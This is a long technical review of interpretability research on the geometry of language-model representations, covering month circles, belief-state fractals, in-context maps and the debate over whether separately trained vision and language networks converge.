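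A plot of averaged activations can show that a shape is present, but regularities in the training text may be enough to produce it. Whether a model uses the shape depends on the task and the layer. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but cannot use it to count forward, and Llama-3.1-8B adds months without rotating its circle of months. Replacing one day's point on the circle with another's tests only whether the model uses the points labeled as days. Testing the curve itself requires predicting how the model behaves between those points, or showing that a calculation follows the curve when a simpler route would give a different result.

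## Why training produces these shapes, 2024 to 2026

Many language models represent months in a circle and years along a curve, although nobody designs these shapes. The same shapes appear in simple word vectors, which are learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shapes from a regularity in those counts.

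The derivation starts from M*, the table of normalized co-occurrences that closely predicts what word2vec learns. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals the table's entry for that pair. The entries for the 12 months then determine the shape their vectors form.

### Seasons on a circle

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. With four seasons, for example, the entry could be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0.2 for opposite seasons.

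| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is a cosine that completes one cycle in four steps. Multiplying the table by this list gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is 0.8 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The matching sine, (0, 1, 0, −1), also has eigenvalue 0.8. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.2, and the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.2.

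Waves are eigenvectors for any number of evenly spaced points on a circle. Write C(m) for the entry of two points m steps apart, and multiply the table for n points by a cosine with k cycles. The result at position i, with each sum running over all m, is

Σ C(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/n) = cos(2πki/n) Σ C(m) cos(2πkm/n) − sin(2πki/n) Σ C(m) sin(2πkm/n)

The last sum is 0, because C has the same value for m steps forward and m steps back. This leaves the original cosine times a number. The symmetry alone makes the eigenvectors waves, and the values of C affect only their eigenvalues.

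Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' coordinates. Centering the vectors removes the pattern that is the same for every season.

| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

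The first two coordinates place the seasons in order on a circle. The third moves them alternately up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle. Real embeddings of the months also form a saddle.

On Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For many evenly spaced points, a wave with n cycles per year then has a size proportional to

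1 / √(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If that takes three months, the wave with two cycles per year is 56 percent as large as the yearly one, and the wave with three cycles is 39 percent as large. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the first two principal components shows a plain circle.

### Years, ripples and linear probes

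Years do not form a cycle, because 1700 does not follow 2020. The entry for two years can still depend only on the time between them, but the first and last years have neighbors on only one side. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for entries that decline exponentially with the time between years. The components are again sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first rises over most of the range, and the second has the same value at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an open arc.

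Later components oscillate faster and add ripples to the arc. Gurnee's team had attributed the ripples in their line-break study to compression. The two explanations are compatible, because compression keeps only the slowest waves, and a sum of a few waves overshoots and wobbles where the full sum would be smooth.

The waves also explain how a linear probe can read a date from a curve. A probe computes a weighted sum of coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line:

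x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …), for x between −1 and 1

The first term accounts for 61 percent of the variance in x, the first three for 83 percent and the first ten for 94 percent. The squared error of a probe that uses r components falls roughly as 1/r, or as 1/√r for positions on a two-dimensional map. The proof covers the periodic case, but probes for the years 1900 to 2020 in Wikipedia word vectors also improved at about the predicted rate. A probe that predicts dates accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model has one special direction for time.

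### Real vectors, and months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues compared their formulas with word vectors for 25,000 words, computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and with activations from Gemma 2 2B. The predicted circle and arc closely match the plots from both. The Wikipedia curve has small kinks at the years around the two world wars, because so many articles concern those years that they don't fit the pattern of the other years.

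Some features need other explanations. "May" sits off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, years that share their last digits have similar activations because each digit is a separate token. Real tables also have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, although their relative sizes and frequencies fit.

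In another experiment, the researchers removed all direct evidence about which months belong together by setting every entry in the table for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, although they edited the table rather than the text. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the original values of the entries.

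The information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each word i has a favorite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages 0 over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the difference between their favorite times. The symmetry then follows from the calendar and does not have to be assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the entries between months changes only 144 cells, so in a large vocabulary the waves hardly move. The same reasoning explained why analogies survive the removal of all gender pairs.

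Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle in a table that contained only them and the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. Compression also matters, because vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary would reproduce the edited table, including its zeros. The study tested these deletions only on word vectors and did not retrain a language model on the altered text.

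### Why two-valued concepts become directions

An extension of the seasonal model gives each word a time of year and several two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal. The circle for time of year and the attribute directions then occupy perpendicular parts of the space. But this is still a theory of word pairs, whereas a language model predicts each token from its whole context.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied next-token prediction with a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts determine the next token. They showed that the softmax objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favor linear representations. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach certain solutions when many would fit the data equally well.

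A small calculation shows how gradient descent can contribute. If an activation h were free to move by itself, one training step on a context followed by token y would change it by

Δh = η (g(y) − Σ p(z) g(z))

where g(z) is the stored output vector for token z, p(z) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take two contexts with the same activation, one followed by "queen" and the other by "king". Their steps differ by η (g(queen) − g(king)), so the activations separate along exactly the offset that distinguishes the two words. In a real network, all contexts share weights, so the activations cannot move this freely.

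Jiang's team found the linear structure in networks trained on data from their simplified model, and tests on LLaMA-2 confirmed some further predictions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) extends this kind of analysis beyond two-valued concepts. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) shows that accurate prediction arranges tokens by the whole distribution of contexts in which they occur, which generalizes the reason skip-gram puts "cat" near "dog".

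Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that models tended to represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, more linearly when the two words of each fact occurred together more often in the training text. This held at every stage of training. The correlation doesn't establish that co-occurrence is the cause, because words that often occur together are usually common in general. Training on text without the pairs would test whether the co-occurrences themselves matter, as the experiment with the months did for word vectors.

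### What pairs of words leave out

Several studies cited by Karkada and colleagues found that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. Pairwise statistics could therefore supply a first layout that later training refines. Gemma's representation of the word "May" shows a refinement that pairwise statistics cannot describe. The representation stays off the circle of months in every layer when the word appears alone, but moves toward its place on the circle over successive layers when the word follows "The month of the year is".

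A text can also be partly predictable even when pairs of its symbols contain no information about it. One example is a stream of bits in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No two bits are correlated, so every entry of M* is 0, and a theory based on M* predicts no structure. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on this stream and found a detailed geometry anyway.

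Their prediction concerns hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes step by step and each step emits a token. Their main example has three states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or switches to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

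An ideal predictor receives only the letters and keeps a probability for each of the three states. Shai's team call this set of probabilities a belief. It starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and an A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, while a B after the first A gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The three numbers add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating these maps produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

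Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions to predict the next letter, then used linear regression to predict the belief from the final activations. The regression found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on only 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the center, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

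In this process, however, different beliefs lead to different predictions for the next letter, so the fractal might only reflect those predictions. In the stream of bits, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The next bit is random both at the start of a group and after a first bit of 0, but in the second case the third bit will copy the second. A predictor has to remember which case it is in to predict the later bits. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. The comparison somewhat favors beliefs, because the regression had been fitted to them.

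Shai and colleagues could read this geometry only by combining the activations from all layers. The last layer can discard information that does not affect the next token. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the bits perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the linear layout, which comes from training. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the beliefs, and their largest process had five hidden states.

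### A hidden variable in ordinary prose

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested the idea on more realistic text. Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged on an imaginary ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed, always to a neighboring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

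A linear probe on the new model predicted the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knew exactly how the text was made, with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess about the active direction was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. A model trained on text whose direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Much of the new model's score therefore comes from recognizing the directions rather than from having learned the ring.

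Jerpelea shows that the neat ring produced by averaging the activations for each direction is misleading. Just after a switch, an activation still carries traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbor. These traces pull neighboring averages together and can produce a ring even if the model has not arranged the directions that way. When the averages included only tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38 percent of the variance among the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Neither control model showed this.

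Searching existing large models for beliefs carries a similar risk. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that several learned directions can span a triangle or similar shape just because each covers part of one variable's range, much as ten directions covered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Maps formed within a prompt

The text in a model's prompt can also shape its embedding geometry, without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of these words produced by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbor of the one before. After enough steps, the average activations for the words formed the same grid, and the model predicted valid next words.

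The researchers measured the change with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ|² over all pairs of neighboring words, where hᵢ is the average activation of word i. The energy fell as the prompt grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The lowest-energy layouts on a ring are a sine and a cosine, the same waves as before, excluding the trivial solution in which all words coincide. When the researchers arranged the weekdays in a scrambled order on a ring, the circle for the usual order stayed in the first two principal components, and the circle for the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

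Park, Lee and colleagues concluded that the model can do the task because it reorganizes its representations. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. One kind of attention head copies information about the previous token into the current position. Another kind uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. This works because if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, it is a valid next step when "apple" appears again.

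Switching off the 32 heads most specialized in the second job lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid, whereas switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Arditi also took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its grid neighbors, which was enough to make the grid appear. As in Jerpelea's experiment, averaging activations that contain traces of their neighbors can produce the map. Averaging does not explain why the grid emerges only late in the prompt, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

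Copying does not seem to fully explain these shapes. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt and found both shapes in perpendicular parts of the space. Moving late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also made the model favor grid steps that were absent from the ring prompt, though the grid prompt may have contained them. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by letting each point of a hidden grid produce any of four words. The model gave higher scores to words from neighboring points even when the two words had never occurred together in the prompt.

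Models have more trouble using such a map for another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked the model to apply it to a new word. Open models were right about 40 percent of the time on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but often couldn't apply it to the map. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids.

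In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the results without any training by putting up to 32 complete solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and its own placement of the words. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, even when the examples used a different kind of grid. Probes recovered the map equally well with or without the examples, but the examples changed its position in the space, and probes trained on prompts with examples failed on activations from prompts without them.

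Erasing the map from the activations also did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, with the examples than without them. This suggests that the models had begun to rely at least partly on the map. Matsutani and colleagues caution that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that cannot be the answer.

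## Whether separately trained networks build the same space, 2024 to 2026

Shared text statistics can explain why the months form a circle in several language models and in simple word vectors. A much broader claim is that capable networks come to arrange almost everything the same way, even if one was trained only on text and another only on photographs.

### Comparing relations instead of coordinates

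To test whether two networks have built the same space, researchers run the same inputs through both and compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. For a vision model and a language model, they use images paired with their captions. They do not compare coordinates directly, because rotating a space changes its coordinates but not the distances between points, and the two networks may have different numbers of dimensions. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) also notes that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence.

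Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all these relations at once. Let X be a table with one row per input, containing the first network's activations, and let Y be the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average, one computes the inner product of every pair of rows in X, and likewise in Y. CKA is the cosine between these two tables of inner products, each treated as one long vector. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives a shorter way to calculate it:

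CKA(X, Y) = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |M| is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it unevenly does not.

Nearest-neighbor overlap compares which inputs are closest to each other in two spaces, ignoring the exact distances. For each input, the overlap is the fraction of its k nearest other inputs in one space that are also among its k nearest in the other. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

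| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | truck, dog | 1 |
| car | 7 | 10 | truck, horse | truck, horse | 2 |
| truck | 9 | 7 | car, horse | horse, car | 2 |

The lists share 9 of 10 entries, so the overlap is 0.9. With only five words, even unrelated spaces would score 0.5 on average, which is k/(n − 1). The CKA of these two spaces is 0.78. Moving "car" and "truck" 100 units further from the animals in A would lower the CKA to 0.74 but leave the overlap at 0.9.

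### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks supposedly learn a model of the world that produces them.

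Huh and colleagues rely partly on earlier experiments in which researchers joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a small trained layer in between, and found that the combination still worked. Huh's team also compared 78 vision models that differ in design, training data and training task. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar neighbor lists, while the weaker models differed more from one another.

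They also compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbor lists for the captions matched a vision model's lists for the images. Language models whose lists matched more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer possible solutions. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. Training also favors simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

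"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) supports its proposed endpoint with a calculation for an idealized world of separate events. Each event produces one image and one text, and no two events share an image or a text. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching texts, so both pairs have the same pointwise mutual information (PMI). With training like skip-gram's, inner products between embeddings approach PMI plus a constant, so the vision and language networks would learn the same relations between their embeddings. In a test on colors, the layouts obtained from co-occurrence in photographs and from models trained on text both resembled the layout of human color perception.

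Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot fully agree if their inputs contain different information. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and no photograph can express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

The highest overlap between vision and language models was 0.16, so their lists of ten neighbors shared 1.6 entries on average. Unrelated models would be expected to share about 0.1 entries when there are 1,024 inputs. The agreement is therefore far above chance but still low, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

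Even complete agreement between networks would not establish that their shared space represents reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone cannot determine what a representation is about.

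### Translation without paired examples

If two spaces have the same shape, we should be able to translate between them without knowing which points correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Its program, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each of two models, with each model's vectors computed from different passages than the other's. It learns to map both kinds of vector into a common space and from there into either original space.

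During training, other networks try to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to fool them. This alone would only make the translated vectors look right as a group, and passages about sport could land where the other model puts passages about cooking. The training therefore also penalizes three kinds of error:

- a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own space should be unchanged
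- so should a vector translated into the other space and back
- the inner products between vectors should survive translation

Dropping either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy for one pair of models from 91 percent to zero.

Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one model's space to another's and tested whether each was closer to the target model's own vector for the same passage than to its vectors for 8,191 other passages. Across 20 source-target pairs drawn from five models, 82 to 100 percent of translated vectors passed this test. Six of the pairs provide little evidence because they involve only the three models based on BERT, whose vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so the result is strong evidence of shared structure.

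The cosine similarities are less informative. Vectors translated from Granite to GTE, which are built on different base models, had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct vectors. An older matching method reached 0.85 even though it almost never identified the right passage.

The method is also fragile. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 percent accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the training data, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The main results use the best of several runs. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Translation into the text space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, succeeded at most 35 percent of the time.

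These translations can expose information about the original text if a database of embeddings is stolen. Jha and colleagues translated vectors into a familiar space, then used an existing program to reconstruct text from them. They used GPT-4o to evaluate whether the reconstructions revealed anything about 50 corporate emails, and for some pairs of models it detected leaks for as many as 80 percent. Any leaked information counted, which is a low standard, but some reconstructions contained names and financial details.

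Matching images with words is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) took ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. For each category, they averaged a vision model's vectors for the images and a language model's vectors for descriptions. They then searched for the assignment of names to image categories that made the distances between the image averages most similar to the distances between the text averages. If two image categories are close together and far from a third, the two might be "cat" and "dog" and the third "airplane". Telling the cats from the dogs depends on smaller differences in their distances to other categories.

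Ten names can be assigned in 3,628,800 ways, and a random assignment gets 10 percent right on average. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80 percent on one set of photographs and 100 percent on another, with different language models. Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets accurately, mostly of fewer than 40 categories, but they had used the true pairing to select categories on which the two models agreed. Those results show that well-matched subsets exist, but they don't show that anyone could find them without knowing the true pairing.

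### How much agreement is chance

The trend toward convergence could also come from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

Width can raise the similarity score of two unrelated networks. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each input resembles only itself. The two networks then produce similar tables of inner products, and their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high. For vectors with independent random coordinates, CKA is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. This gives 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so width affects them less. Width does not affect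 the chance level of neighbor overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks, which is k/(n − 1).

The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores tends to be higher by chance than the highest of 100.

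To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and repeated the whole search over layers each time. They set a threshold c at the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceeded, then converted each real score s into (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s was below c. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, a CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs agreed more on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one. It is a narrower claim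 because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbors, but models can agree on neighbors without agreeing on distances.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that CKA covers the whole space and depends on distances, while neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances. To separate these two differences, they connected all the inputs in each space by the tree with the smallest total length and counted the links that the trees share. This measure covers the whole space without comparing distances, and it still rose with model size after the correction. When they also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both local and global measures. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, globally as well as locally, but much less on how far apart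 those items are.

The tree score may reflect less global structure than it seems to. Each tree always links every input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links make up about 88 percent of the links the two trees share. The score therefore largely measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with k = 1.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction. When researchers shuffle the captions and keep the highest score, that score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models really agree. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed a CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend with language-model size kept its original direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

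Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs, n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that overlap falls sharply on larger test sets and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest of 1,000 inputs are the closest 1 percent, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01 percent, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When they increased the number of neighbors compared, k, in proportion to n, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several settings. This is consistent with the finding that fine detail differs, but it means that a single overlap score has little meaning without k and n.

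### Networks and visual cortex

Huh and colleagues suggested that brains may be converging on the same representation as neural networks. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default and collects evidence of where it fails. Networks account for only about half of the variation in neurons' responses in high-level visual cortex, and this share has barely changed in ten years. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which vision models above about 70 percent accuracy predicted these responses less well than less accurate models did. Another study found that with more training data, models keep behaving more like people, but their match to neurons levels off.

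Muzellec and Kar found in 2026 that predicting a network's units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from a network. Mineault takes this to mean that networks represent more dimensions than brains do, perhaps including many brittle features. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from neurons, which supports this interpretation. But recordings cover only a small sample of neurons, so some of the unpredictable units may correspond to neurons that nobody measured.

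A 2025 study by Chen and Bonner seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it found a small set of dimensions common to brains and many networks. Mineault explains this result by saying that the study's method gives most weight to directions along which activations vary widely. Networks can share those few directions and still differ in many others along which activations vary less.

### Distinctions that people may not be able to name

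Even if networks learn the same space, people may not be able to understand what they share. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether a language model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate one, measure it and predict the effect of changing it without being able to say what it means.

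They argue formally that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, some of its properties have no finite description. All finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the sets of those states cannot. Each set is a possible property, so there are more properties than descriptions.

Counting sets cannot show whether the distinctions a network computes have a description short enough for a person to grasp. Sets of whole numbers also outnumber finite descriptions, but that doesn't mean a pocket calculator uses concepts beyond human reach. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sets being counted are arbitrary and that a real network has finitely many states, so a list could describe any property. That list might be impossibly long, but a network's weights and the rules for running it already form a finite description of every distinction it computes.

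Finding mostly familiar concepts is weak evidence that models contain few unfamiliar ones, because the search methods favor concepts researchers already know. Probes need labels, and steering vectors usually come from contrasts that someone has chosen, such as true and false. Researchers tend to judge even methods that start without labels, like sparse autoencoders, by the directions people can name.

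Still, people can understand a concept even if they have no word for it. English speakers can learn the distinction between light and dark blue, for which Russian has separate basic words. Similarly, no everyday word matched the directions for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one sentence is enough to explain them.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that appear reliably, affect the model's behavior when changed, and have no stable interpretation despite every attempt to find one. The last condition is the hardest to establish. For example, a sparse autoencoder direction that researchers can't interpret may just be a poor way of dividing up ordinary concepts. A candidate would be more convincing if different methods found it and it recurred in separately trained models. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether such representations exist as an open empirical question.

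### Reusing a finding in another model

If one model's activations were an exact rotation of another's, researchers could rotate a probe or a steering vector along with them and use it in the second model. Agreement on neighbors is not enough for this. Suppose each model groups statements into four tight clusters:

| Cluster | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False, about cities | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
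| True, about cities | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| False, about numbers | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| True, about numbers | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

If every statement's nearest neighbors are the same members of its own cluster in both models, the overlap is 1. In model A, the second coordinate separates true statements from false ones for both subjects, but no straight line separates them in model B, so a linear probe for truth works only in A.

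The spaces of real models may be easier to map onto each other. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough to produce good image captions. Researchers with access to both models can run the same inputs through each, fit such a map and use it to transfer a direction. Unless the map is a rotation, probes and steering vectors need different conversions. Only an intervention in the second model can show whether the direction has the same effect there. If the direction represents a distinction that nobody can name, a successful transfer would show where that distinction is in the second model and what it does there, but not what it means.
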